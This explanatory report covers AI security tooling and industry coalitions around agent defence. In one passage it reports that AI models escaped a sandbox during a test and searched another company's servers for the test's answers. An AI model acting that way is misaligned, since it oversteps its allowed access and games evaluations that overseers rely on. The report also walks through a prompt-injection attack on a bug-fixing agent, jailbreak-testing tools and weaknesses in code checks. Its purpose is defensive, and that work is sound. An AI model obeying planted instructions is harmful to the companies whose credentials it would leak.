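# Open-source coalitions and closed frontier labs on shared AI security tools: the trade-offs of joining and staying out

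## What AI security tools are and how companies came to pool them

AI security tools are the software, models and data that people use to protect AI systems, or to protect other software with AI. Many technology companies build them, and since 2023 some have set up groups to pool the work. Some groups are open and publish code and draft rules that anyone may use, while others work confidentially among frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier lab counts as closed if it does not release its best models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run a model.

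### Two jobs under one name

"AI security" covers two jobs. One is protecting AI systems, both from attackers and from the systems' own errors. OASIS Open (2024), the standards body that hosts an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists attacks such as stealing a model, poisoning the data it learns from, and prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. Even without an attacker, a model with access to a company's files can delete the wrong folder because it misread a request.

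The other job is using AI to protect software in general, most of which contains no AI. A model reads a program's code, looks for a flaw that an intruder could use, tries to demonstrate that the flaw is real, and may draft a repair. Microsoft's MDASH works similarly. It coordinates specialised AI systems that find suspected bugs, debate them and prove which ones an attacker could exploit, according to *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA's launch statement for an open coalition.

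NIST, the US government's standards institute, separates the same two jobs in its draft Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025. It adds a third area, resilience against attackers who use AI. That area describes a type of attacker, and defenders would still respond with tools that do one of the two jobs or with ordinary security products.

Some security tools are riskier to share than others. A program that finds exploitable flaws in whatever code its user supplies would be far more useful to an attacker than one that records what a company's AI systems did, which would be of little use. Arguments about whether security tools should be open often treat the two kinds as the same.

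### One agent, part by part

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. For example, an agent that fixes bugs for a software company might read a customer's bug report, change the relevant code, run the tests and submit the change. An attacker could file a report with an instruction near the bottom to copy the company's passwords to an outside address. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published in August 2026, matches open tools to most of the parts of an agent system that could stop that instruction from exposing the passwords.

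The model reads the report and produces text in response, such as a plan, some code or a request to open a file. The company's orders and the attacker's both arrive as text, and a model can confuse them. Testing tools check for this weakness before anybody relies on the model. NVIDIA's garak tests a model for prompt injection, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse). Microsoft's PyRIT automates red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The model file needs protection too, because some formats for storing weights can carry hidden code that runs when somebody loads the file. Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, prevents this.

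The harness is the software around the model that gives it context, runs its tool calls and limits what it can do. When the model's output requests a file, the harness fetches the file and feeds the contents back. NVIDIA compares the model to a brain and the harness to the body that acts. An attacker's instruction does no harm until the harness carries out a request that follows from it. Amazon's Strands Agents is an open toolkit for building agents, and NVIDIA's NOOA is an open research framework for harnesses. They are useful for security mainly because a tester can trace what happened inside and find the step at which a bug report led to a request for passwords.

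Identity tools establish which agent is making a request, and permission tools determine what it may do. SPIFFE and its companion software SPIRE give each program a cryptographic identity that other systems can check. Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon, lets a company write rules such as "this agent may edit this one code repository". Its decisions are deterministic, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. If no rule lets the bug-fixing agent read passwords, Cedar denies the request even if a bug report has fooled the model into making it.

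A guardrail is a filter, rule or trained refusal meant to stop a model from giving or doing something harmful. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails helps a company enforce its safety policies, and Shieldstral, from the French developer Mistral, is a separate model that classifies content by safety. Either might flag the line about passwords before it causes harm, but an attacker can keep rewording the line until it gets through. Filters also block some legitimate requests, because the text of a real attack looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it.

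Logs record what the agent did. Uber's ADR reconstructs the whole chain from prompt to reasoning to tool call to outcome. It runs a lightweight check on everything and investigates only likely threats in depth. NVIDIA says ADR handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 devices. These figures show that the tool runs at scale but don't measure how many attacks it catches. Numbat, from the AI search company Perplexity, keeps a similar record on macOS, Linux and Windows machines and can also block actions.

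Isolation confines the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off space on the computer, so that failures elsewhere do less damage. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see, touch and do. A sandbox that blocks connections to unknown addresses keeps the passwords inside even if the model follows the attacker's instruction, the guardrail misses it and the permissions are too loose.

Companies do not all divide the agent into the same parts. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* divides it into seven layers and includes two things that the bug-fixing example leaves out: recovery, such as rolling back the agent's changes, and a base of trusted hardware that protects the keys. NVIDIA lists Cisco's DefenseClaw under models but describes it as a governance layer on top of OpenShell. These terms are not settled, and most of the descriptions come from the companies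 that make the tools.

### Open source, open weights and who gets the benefit

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence. For example, a security team that distrusts a test in the open-source scanner garak can read the test's code and write a better one. Much of the software that needs protecting is also open source. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial software codebases contain open-source components. The foundation is a non-profit that hosts many of the projects discussed here.

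An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on their own machines. The developer may keep the training data and training code private. Some developers publish more than the weights. NVIDIA, for example, releases datasets and training techniques alongside its Nemotron models. The practical advantage for security work is that no provider can refuse a request. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to analyse an intrusion into its own systems after closed tools blocked the work.

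Open weights do not make a model as transparent as open source code. A programmer can, with effort, work out what source code will do by reading it, but nobody can reliably do the same with a model's billions of weights. Open weights do let a defender test a model without supervision, alter it and keep sensitive data in-house.

Economists also distinguish public goods from club goods, a distinction that cuts across the first. A public good is open to all, and many people can use it at once. Safetensors is a fair example from security, because anyone may adopt the format and one more user takes nothing away from the others. A club good can also serve many people at once, but its owners can withhold it from non-members. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit of frontier labs, runs an exchange of this kind, in which members tell one another about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities.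 Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts the exchange to member firms. A warning about a new jailbreak would be just as useful to a small developer outside the Forum, and passing it on would take almost no effort.

Open weights are a public good once a developer publishes them under a permissive licence, but the computers needed to run a very large model are not. A hospital can therefore do less with the same free download than a cloud company can.

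### Why companies spend too little on shared security

Suppose 200 companies rely on the same open-source library, and a thorough audit would cost $300,000. The audit would spare each company $5,000 in expected losses, or $1 million in total, so it is worth doing. But no single company will pay for it, because each would save only $5,000.

Suppose a repair costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* companies. The group gains whenever *n* × *b* is greater than *c*, but a company acting alone pays only when *b* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *b* and *n* × *b*, the repair is worth making but goes unmade unless somebody organises the payment.

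If the 200 companies split the cost of the audit equally, each pays $1,500 and comes out $3,500 ahead. But a company that pays nothing while the others cover its share comes out $5,000 ahead, because it can still download the repaired library. If enough companies reason this way, the audit does not happen. This model is crude, since real companies differ in size and a large cloud provider may have enough at stake to pay for the whole audit itself. It predicts that companies will spend less on shared security than would be best for them as a group, but they may still spend a good deal.

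A company that tells its rivals how an attacker broke into its systems risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to the companies that hear the warning. The Frontier Model Forum spent a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the members could tell one another and what legal protection they needed.

The shortfall is visible among open-source maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, often as volunteers. They now receive large numbers of security reports generated by AI tools, and somebody has to read each one. When the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, it described these maintainers as overworked and said that the Open Source Security Foundation, which it hosts, would help them sort the reports. The donors are pooling money to pay for a public good, since everyone receives the protection.

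A club avoids the free-rider problem by excluding those who do not contribute, but outsiders then go without something the club could have given them at little extra cost. In security, some of those outsiders are attackers, which the textbook account of club goods does not consider. Publishing a description of an unrepaired flaw is dangerous, so secrecy may be justified even where nobody is trying to make free riders contribute.

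Some arrangements combine restricted and open sharing. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites to harden the open-source software that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on (Linux Foundation, 2026). It invites organisations that contribute engineers or money to take part, and it runs a confidential process for coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. A limited group learns about flaws early, but everyone gets the repaired code.

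### From a forum of four labs to an open coalition

Before these groups existed, each company largely worked out its own practice. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* noted in 2024 that some firms had historically followed weaker security practices than others, and that many of the companies then joining forces already had standards of their own for AI or were writing them. The main events since 2023 are these:

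- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) gives safety research, best practices and information sharing among its aims.
- 18 July 2024: OASIS Open launches the Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding sponsors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI, to develop shared guidance and tools.
- 28 March 2025: the Frontier Model Forum announces that all its member firms have signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern as its three categories.
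- 7 April 2026: Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announces that selected organisations may use an unreleased model to find and fix flaws in important software.
- 27 July 2026: NVIDIA and partners launch the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools. The Linux Foundation's announcement that day names 37 organisations, and by 4 August the Alliance has more than 120.
- 2 September 2026: the Linux Foundation announces that it is taking the Alliance under its governance, which Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports as a move to a "neutral home".

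The groups of 2023 to 2025 mostly shared research, guidance and warnings. In 2026 companies began pooling working tools on a larger scale while arguing about open-weight models. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* places the Alliance's launch just after the developer MoonshotAI released Kimi-K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. In the week before the launch, the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others had signed an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict such models. The Alliance was therefore both a place to share code and a party to a policy dispute from its first day.

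Companies share several kinds of thing in these arrangements. The first is code and weights, which cost almost nothing to copy and which no one can recall. The Linux Foundation supports open weights but accepts that no single developer can control them after release. The second is information that warns of an attacker, a jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw. It may lose its value or do harm if it reaches the wrong people. The third is access to a model. The lab keeps the weights and lets chosen defenders send requests, which it can count, charge for and cut off.

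The fourth is rules, such as security standards and procedures for reporting incidents, which do little until many organisations follow them. For example, the Alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) sets out how companies would report incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. These reports would be confidential. The draft is a public request for comments, so outsiders can propose changes before anyone adopts it.

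## Who belongs to which group and what membership commits them to

On 27 July 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it was an "inaugural partner" in the Open Secure AI Alliance. A week later it was one of five companies leading the draft of the Alliance's incident-reporting rules, and on 27 August it signed an open letter on cyber defence that OpenAI had organised. Drafting rules takes staff time, while signing the letter required no resources, but headlines tend to treat all three as joining.

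### What each relationship requires

The published commitments of founding partners vary widely between groups. Founders of Akrites, the project for hardening critical open-source software, commit engineers, security expertise and money, according to the Linux Foundation. The Open Secure AI Alliance has published no comparable duty. On its site, it invites partners to contribute tools, models or research, work with foundations on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers, but it lists no dues or minimum contribution.

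The agreement a company accepts when it enrols may add terms, as agreements for other Linux Foundation projects do. For example, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which raises and spends money on technology for protecting data while a computer is processing it, requires companies to be Linux Foundation members before they can join.

Dues-paying members have clearer obligations and rights. Companies that sponsor the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) pay for its administration, legal work and events. In return, CoSAI offers them a seat on the governing board with one vote per organisation, a vote on specifications and a say in which open-source licences the group uses (*Join Us*). Members of the Frontier Model Forum also have a written information-sharing agreement.

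Contributing code is separate from membership. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* lets anyone contribute to the coalition's workstreams, whether or not their employer pays dues. A company that publishes code can stop maintaining it at any time. Some of the work that NVIDIA credits to Alliance members also belongs to other bodies. For instance, Hugging Face offered its Safetensors format to the PyTorch Foundation, and HPE contributes to the identity tools SPIFFE and SPIRE. A stated plan is weaker than a contribution. SpaceXAI has released the code of its programming agent, Grok Build, but at the launch it had said only that it planned to release the weights of its Grok models.

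A signatory endorses a text and commits only to what it says. Taking part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, by contrast, shows that Anthropic selected an organisation and that the organisation wanted to use the model, but it is poor evidence of the organisation's position on open tools.

### How the Alliance grew from 37 names to 122

Press counts of the Alliance's founders differ. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* lists 36 names besides NVIDIA, for a total of 37. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) gives roughly two dozen. The figure of 37 is better because it comes from counting names.

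Eight days later, on 4 August, NVIDIA said the Alliance had more than 120 members. Amazon was the most important addition, and by then it was contributing two projects, the Cedar authorisation language and the Strands Agents toolkit. NVIDIA's partner list had 122 names on 25 October, including all 37 from the launch, so almost all of the growth came in the first eight days. The true number could be higher, because NVIDIA may have stopped updating its page after the Linux Foundation took over.

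The list's 122 names also represent fewer than 122 separate organizations. It counts GitHub separately from its owner, Microsoft, and Red Hat separately from its owner, IBM. It also includes vLLM, an open-source program for running models. SiliconANGLE listed the investment firm BlackRock as a member in August, but BlackRock is not among the 122.

NVIDIA calls every organisation on the list an inaugural partner, including Amazon and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. Sneddon (2026) reported in *Canonical joins the Open Secure AI Alliance*, published on 3 September, that Canonical had "recently joined", so the label doesn't show that a company was there at the start. The total measures how many organisations were willing to be named as partners, and a partner that has contributed a widely used tool counts the same as one that has contributed nothing.

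### The cyber-defence letter of 27 August 2026

OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* a month after the Alliance's launch. The signatories warn that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and that defenders have limited time to prepare. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and IBM. By 1 September there were more than 200, according to Rob Smith's op-ed for the news site CyberScoop, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026).

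The signatories address four groups:

- **Every organisation** should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and set a higher standard for the software it buys and builds, including code that AI has written.
- **Security companies and their technology partners** should test their defences continuously against the newest AI capabilities, help operators of critical infrastructure to install AI tools, and share threat intelligence.
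- **Governments** should coordinate defence, pay for it where essential services lack staff or money, and impose costs on attackers. They should also speed up trusted access, the arrangements under which labs lend restricted models to vetted defenders.
- **Frontier labs** should provide model access, funding, training and hands-on help, above all to poorly funded defenders of critical infrastructure. They should also make it possible to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it, and share tools and threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers.

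Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* described the request to labs as one for access to their most capable models during major incidents. The text on OpenAI's site mentions only "responsible model access" and contains no promise about incidents. The difference matters because closed tools had blocked Hugging Face in the middle of an incident a few weeks earlier.

Signing the letter committed nobody to a measurable duty. Axios found no commitments, deadlines or specific investments in it, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* noted that it doesn't specify which signatories will provide the funding and support, or when. SecurityWeek reported that, alongside the letter, OpenAI promised to subsidise access to its Daybreak Cyber models for public bodies, non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure.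 It also promised to let companies test their defences with its models through authorised partners, and to continue publishing security tools and findings. These promises don't bind the other signatories.

Good evidence supports the warning itself. Smith cites CrowdStrike's figures for the first half of 2026, which cover flaws with a published proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack). Of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw against these flaws, 88 percent came within 48 hours of publication. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) instead gives 88 percent as the share of newly published demonstrations that attackers picked up within 48 hours, which would be much more alarming. Smith's version describes how fast attackers move when they do attack, but not how many flaws they use. Even so, a company that installs patches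 once a quarter would be far too late for most of the attacks CrowdStrike saw.

The signatories' claim that AI gives defenders a chance to clear weaknesses built up over years is harder to support. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if the repairs have to wait for a planned shutdown. John Gallagher, a vice president at the device-security company Viakoo, told SiliconANGLE that repair in factories and critical infrastructure is "glacial", because operators must negotiate maintenance windows and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. He also used the phrase "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers" to describe a lab that warns of disaster while shipping more capable models.

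Smith points out that many of the signatories sell AI defence products, so their warning is also a sales pitch, though this doesn't make it false. He suggests that customers use the letter to question vendors when contracts come up for renewal. The signatories told security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. A hospital can therefore ask a vendor that signed the letter for its containment times this year and last, and the vendor can hardly call the question unfair. Any pressure on signatories to follow the letter comes from customers who ask such questions.

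### A dozen organisations compared

The table shows how twelve organisations relate to the Alliance, the Forum, CoSAI and the August letter. It leaves out Project Glasswing, whose participants are users that Anthropic selects.

| Organisation | Open Secure AI Alliance | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | Letter of 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Led the launch, July 2026 | No | Founder, 2024 | Not in late August |
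| Microsoft | Partner at launch | Founder, 2023 | Founder, 2024 | Signed |
| Amazon | Partner by 4 August 2026 | Member | Founder, 2024 | Signed, as Amazon Web Services |
| Google | Not by 25 October 2026 | Founder, 2023 | Founder, 2024 | Signed |
| Wiz (owned by Google) | Partner by 25 October 2026 | No, but its owner is | Founder, 2024 | Not in late August |
| Meta | Not by 25 October 2026 | Member | Reportedly joined February 2026 | Not in late August |
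| OpenAI | Not by 25 October 2026 | Founder, 2023 | Founder, 2024 | Organised it |
| Anthropic | Not by 25 October 2026 | Founder, 2023 | Founder, 2024 | Signed |
| SpaceXAI | Partner at launch | No | Not a founder | Not in late August, as xAI |
| Hugging Face | Partner at launch | No | Not a founder | Signed |
| CrowdStrike | Partner at launch | No | Not a founder | Signed |
| Linux Foundation | Partner at launch, host since September 2026 | No | Not a founder | Unconfirmed |

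Some cells are better supported than others. The Alliance column comes from NVIDIA's own list, and the CoSAI founders come from SiliconANGLE's 2024 report of the launch. An organisation marked "not a founder" may have joined CoSAI since. The source for Meta's membership is ai-era.pages.dev's *CoSAI*, an unofficial wiki, so the support is weak. The "not in late August" entries come from the security blog flyingpenguin, which listed signers and non-signers around the day the letter appeared. The number of signatories grew by more than half in the following days, so any of those companies could have signed later.

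### Whether the lists show two camps

Coverage of the Alliance often puts NVIDIA and the supporters of open tools on one side and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the other. If that were right, most companies would appear on only one side's lists.

The open-source and closed-lab camps overlap. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, contribute code to the Alliance, and signed OpenAI's letter. NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all been members of CoSAI since 2024. Akrites fits the idea of two camps even less well. Anthropic and Google, which are not in the Alliance, helped found Akrites and help run and fund its work, and NVIDIA's launch statement describes the Alliance as building on it.

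Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, is a partner in the Alliance, but Google is not. Flyingpenguin's tally lists the company as "Wiz (Google)". Wiz and Google joined CoSAI as separate founders in 2024, before Google bought the company. The Alliance's list often names a parent and its subsidiary separately, as it does with IBM and Red Hat, so Wiz's presence doesn't make Google a partner. Wiz can offer its own tools and expertise, but it has no authority to release the weights of Google's models.

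Hugging Face is the most surprising signatory of the letter. OpenAI's own models had carried out the intrusion that Hugging Face investigated in July with an open-weight model. During an internal test of their hacking abilities, they had escaped a sandbox and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, and the letter, signed by Hugging Face, followed a day later, as TechInformed reported. By then, Hugging Face was a founding partner in the Alliance and one of the five companies drafting its incident-reporting rules. It evidently saw no conflict between building open tools with NVIDIA and endorsing OpenAI's call for wider access to defensive AI.

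These cases are hand-picked, but flyingpenguin's tally provides a slightly broader sample of 14 established security companies that signed OpenAI's letter and 7 that did not. Nine of the 14 signers are on the Alliance's list, including Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Okta, compared with only two of the seven non-signers, Netskope and Wiz. If the two groups were rival camps, signers of OpenAI's letter would be less likely than non-signers to join NVIDIA's coalition. A simpler explanation is that some security companies join many more initiatives than others.

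The pattern reverses among the companies that the blog classes as frontier labs. Of the four that signed the letter (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft), only Microsoft is in the Alliance. Of the six that had not signed, four are in it: NVIDIA, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI, which the blog lists as xAI. The other two, Meta and Apple, were on neither list. Ten companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the blogger chose which non-signers to name. But the two tallies suggest that the division exists among some companies that train models and is largely absent among those that sell security.

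### Absence and refusal

The four big labs outside the Alliance (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) appear to have stayed out since its launch. SiliconANGLE reported on 4 August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, and The Stack still counted OpenAI and Anthropic as outsiders when the Linux Foundation took over in September. NVIDIA's list on 25 October included none of the four.

Journalists have interpreted the three labs' absence differently. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reports only the absence, which the list supports. The headline of Cawley's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) says there is "no room" for the three, suggesting that NVIDIA excluded them. In contrast, *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026), from the French site Goodtech, refers to a refusal by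 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither lab is known to have publicly declined an invitation to join, so the evidence doesn't establish a refusal. The evidence for exclusion is no stronger, since NVIDIA invited industry in general to join and the Alliance's site still does. A company may also be absent because its lawyers are reviewing the terms, or because it already belongs to three groups and sees no need for another. Staying out of the Alliance doesn't necessarily mean opposing open models. Google, OpenAI and Meta signed the July letter supporting open-weight models, while Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

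The same caution applies to NVIDIA's absence from OpenAI's letter in late August. New signatures on OpenAI's page are subject to approval, and names were still being added days later, so a tally from around the first day can't show that NVIDIA declined. The labs' absence from the Alliance is stronger evidence of a decision. By October it had lasted three months despite an open invitation and heavy press attention, so it was probably deliberate.

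## Sharing code and model weights in the open

Partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance contribute separate tools rather than a single product that a company can install. Most stay with the companies or foundations that already ran them, and anyone who wants the protection has to choose and connect the tools. The contributions range from long-established standards to a Microsoft scanner that only selected customers can use.

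### One malicious request, tool by tool

In the earlier example of the bug-fixing agent, suppose a bug report contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's database password. The company built the agent with NOOA, runs it inside OpenShell, identifies it with SPIRE and guards its password store with Cedar.

Before the report arrives, the company downloads its model in the Safetensors format, which, unlike Python's older pickle format, can't carry hidden code. A Safetensors file contains only the model's weights and an index listing the name, shape and position of each block of weights, so there is nothing to run. But a safe format doesn't show how the model will behave. If somebody had trained the model to obey a secret phrase, the file would load safely and the model would still obey the phrase.

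The company then tests the model with garak, which sends it batches of prompts known to cause trouble, scores the replies and reports which attacks succeeded. Microsoft's PyRIT is better suited to longer attacks, because it can have one model attack another over several turns, rewording the request after each refusal. Both tools can show the company that its model sometimes follows planted instructions and needs other protection, but neither will block the bug report.

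*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes NOOA, in which an agent is an ordinary Python class and the model acts by writing short pieces of Python for the harness to run. Here the fooled model writes a few lines that open a settings file, read the password and send it to the attacker. NOOA screens the code first and rejects some dangerous commands, such as those that run text as a program. But a bug-fixing agent opens files all the time, so this code passes. NOOA records the code and its output in an event history, where an investigator could find the line that read the password. It also sends traces of each step to a separate viewer, but NVIDIA says tracing switches off without warning if the viewer isn't running. A company that relies on those traces should check that it is getting them.

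OpenShell is the first tool likely to stop the attack. When it creates the sandbox, it fixes which folders the agent can reach, and the operating system's kernel enforces the limit. The code can't read the settings file unless it is in one of those folders, and even then the code still has to contact the attacker's address. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks each outbound request against a written policy and blocks any destination the policy doesn't allow. NVIDIA says the supervisor can also hold the real service credentials and insert them only after a request passes its checks, so the agent may have no usable password to leak. The policy is a text file, so a company can keep old versions to show an auditor what the agent was allowed to do on a given day.

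The model might instead send a request directly to the company's password store. SPIRE has already issued the agent a short-lived certificate after checking facts about the running program, such as which user account started it. The store uses the certificate to confirm that the request comes from the bug-fixing agent. This check stops impostors, but it doesn't stop a genuine agent that is following an attacker's orders. The store then sends the request to Cedar, which denies it because no rule allows it. If the store logs the denial with the agent's identity, the security team learns which agent to investigate.

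The attacker could still tell the agent to paste the password into its reply to the bug report. OpenShell can let an agent read from a service while blocking it from writing to it, but this agent needs to write replies to do its job, so the network policy has to allow them. The company's best protection is to keep the password out of the agent's reach. OpenShell's policy prover can help with this. It uses formal logic to check whether the agent's permissions stay within a boundary that the operator has set, and if they don't, it gives an example of an action that would cross it. However, it can't check whether the operator chose the right boundary.

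None of these tools checks the repair the agent writes. Microsoft's MDASH is built for that kind of work. It first indexes a program's code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Auditor agents then search those places and record suspected flaws with evidence, and a second group of agents argues for and against each one. MDASH merges duplicates and, where the type of bug allows it, builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw. The programmer then gets a failure they can reproduce, which is much easier to act on than a suspicion.

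### Three tests for a contribution

To judge what a contribution adds, it helps to know whether anyone can download it under an open licence, whether it existed before the Alliance, and whether anyone outside the donor maintains it. The Alliance can't take credit for producing software that was already available, and if only the donor maintains a contribution, users may have nobody to fix flaws once the donor loses interest.

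| Tool | Open licence and public download | Existed before the Alliance | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Yes | Yes | Several companies, under a foundation |
| Cedar | Yes | Yes | Amazon created it; a foundation hosts it |
| Safetensors | Yes | Yes | Hugging Face, which has offered it to a foundation |
| garak | Yes | Yes | NVIDIA leads |
| PyRIT | Yes | Yes | Microsoft leads |
| OpenShell | Yes | Yes, in early preview | NVIDIA leads |
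| NOOA | Yes | No, NVIDIA launched it with the Alliance | NVIDIA leads |
| MDASH | No | Yes, in private preview | Microsoft only |

Seven of the eight tools existed before the Alliance, but it can still be useful by making them work together. Some of the August contributions do this. Okta, for example, is developing a way for agents inside OpenShell to connect securely to business applications. Other contributions are new, though their makers might have released them without the Alliance. These include Mistral's Shieldstral and Red Hat's asago, which turns an organisation's written rules into limits on what its agents may do.

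MDASH is the clearest failure to share code in the open. NVIDIA listed it at the launch as part of an "open defense stack", but NVIDIA researchers Furgale and colleagues mark it as not open source. In May 2026 a few customers were testing it in a private preview. By June Microsoft (2026) was offering an expanded preview to "eligible organizations", and in September MeriTalk reported preview access for selected US government customers and authorised partners. These are ordinary steps in launching a commercial product, and none of them lets outsiders read the code.

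Some systems related to MDASH are open source. Several of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. Microsoft notes that all seven finalist teams released their systems as open source. Defenders who can't get MDASH can also try open tools for finding flaws from Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa, which NVIDIA lists among the August contributions. NVIDIA gives no results for these three tools, so a small company would have to test them on its own code to see which works best.

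Other entries on the August list are not complete downloads. Uber released only "key components" of its monitoring system, ADR. Akamai contributes findings from its threat research. NVIDIA describes Wiz's Atlas, which searches for flaws and validates them, without calling it open source.

The contributions of model weights are also uneven. Shieldstral is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Cisco has released two small Antares models that help locate known types of vulnerability in a codebase. Both have an obvious security use. But NVIDIA's list of its open "cybersecurity software and models" includes model families for robots, self-driving vehicles and the life sciences. Security teams can study these models, but they are not really security tools.

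SPIFFE and SPIRE are in the strongest position on maintenance. They belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts software for running large computer systems, and engineers from competing companies work on them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Cedar has also joined the CNCF as a sandbox project, its category for early-stage work. A foundation can protect a project's name and give outsiders a fair way to take part, but it can't guarantee that they will write any code. If NVIDIA stopped work on NOOA, anyone could legally continue it, but somebody would have to pay the engineers.

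### Research code and finished defences

The Linux Foundation announced at the Alliance's launch that NVIDIA was providing NOOA "for general use". NVIDIA calls NOOA research software on the download page and tells users to expect rough edges. It also warns that NOOA's checks on generated code are "not a containment boundary".

The warning is there because NOOA checks code for forbidden patterns before running it, and Python has too many ways of doing the same thing for this to be reliable. A program can open any file with a basic command, load further code from elsewhere on the disk, or reach a blocked function indirectly. NVIDIA says the checks are meant to catch common mistakes and keep the agent from freezing, and won't stop code that is trying to escape. It tells users to run such agents inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox such as OpenShell.

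NOOA therefore helps security mostly by making an agent easier to test and trace. If a company installed only NOOA, believing that an "open security framework" would contain its agents, it could end up worse off because it might give those agents more access. The package is also new, and release 0.0.12 came without provenance metadata, the verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was built. Users can confirm that their download matches the file on the server, but they have less evidence about how that file got there.

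OpenShell is meant to be a containment boundary, but it is still new. In an earlier introduction, NVIDIA called it "alpha software" for one developer in one environment. Its current product page describes central management of many sandboxes for several teams, so it has probably matured since. A bank considering it should ask which of these features are ready for production and who outside NVIDIA has tried to break out of the sandbox. Virtualization & Cloud Review reported that the draft SAFE rules on incident reporting include independent isolation checks among their possible recommendations, and such a check would be particularly valuable for OpenShell.

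### What the performance figures measure

CrowdStrike's best-known figure is the model's 96 percent accuracy in translating analysts' plain-English questions into CrowdStrike's query language for searching security logs. CrowdStrike calls this "valid query accuracy" and says the model beat closed models that CrowdStrike tested but doesn't name. Neither CrowdStrike nor NVIDIA says how many questions the test included or how testers judged the answers. A query can be valid, in the sense that it runs without an error, and still search for the wrong thing.

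The two companies also name different models. CrowdStrike attributes the 96 percent result to Llama Nemotron Super 49B, while NVIDIA's August post mentions it alongside the smaller Nemotron Nano. There may have been two tests with the same score, or NVIDIA may have named the wrong model. The difference matters to a hospital with modest computers because the smaller model would be far cheaper to run. Either way, the figure supports the claim that an adapted open model can do well at one specialised task, but it is little evidence of how well such a model would catch intruders.

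CrowdStrike also reports that a generic harness produced false-positive rates approaching 80 percent in its vulnerability research, and that a harness it developed cut this to about 20 percent with the same class of model. If the rate means the share of reported flaws that were not real, an engineer who reads 100 reports would find about 80 real flaws instead of about 20. But CrowdStrike presents the better harness as its own and doesn't say that it has released it, so other defenders may not be able to use it.

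Uber's figure of 200,000 agent sessions a day, roughly seven per device, measures volume. To judge ADR as a defence, a buyer would need to know how many planted attacks it detected and how many false alarms it raised.

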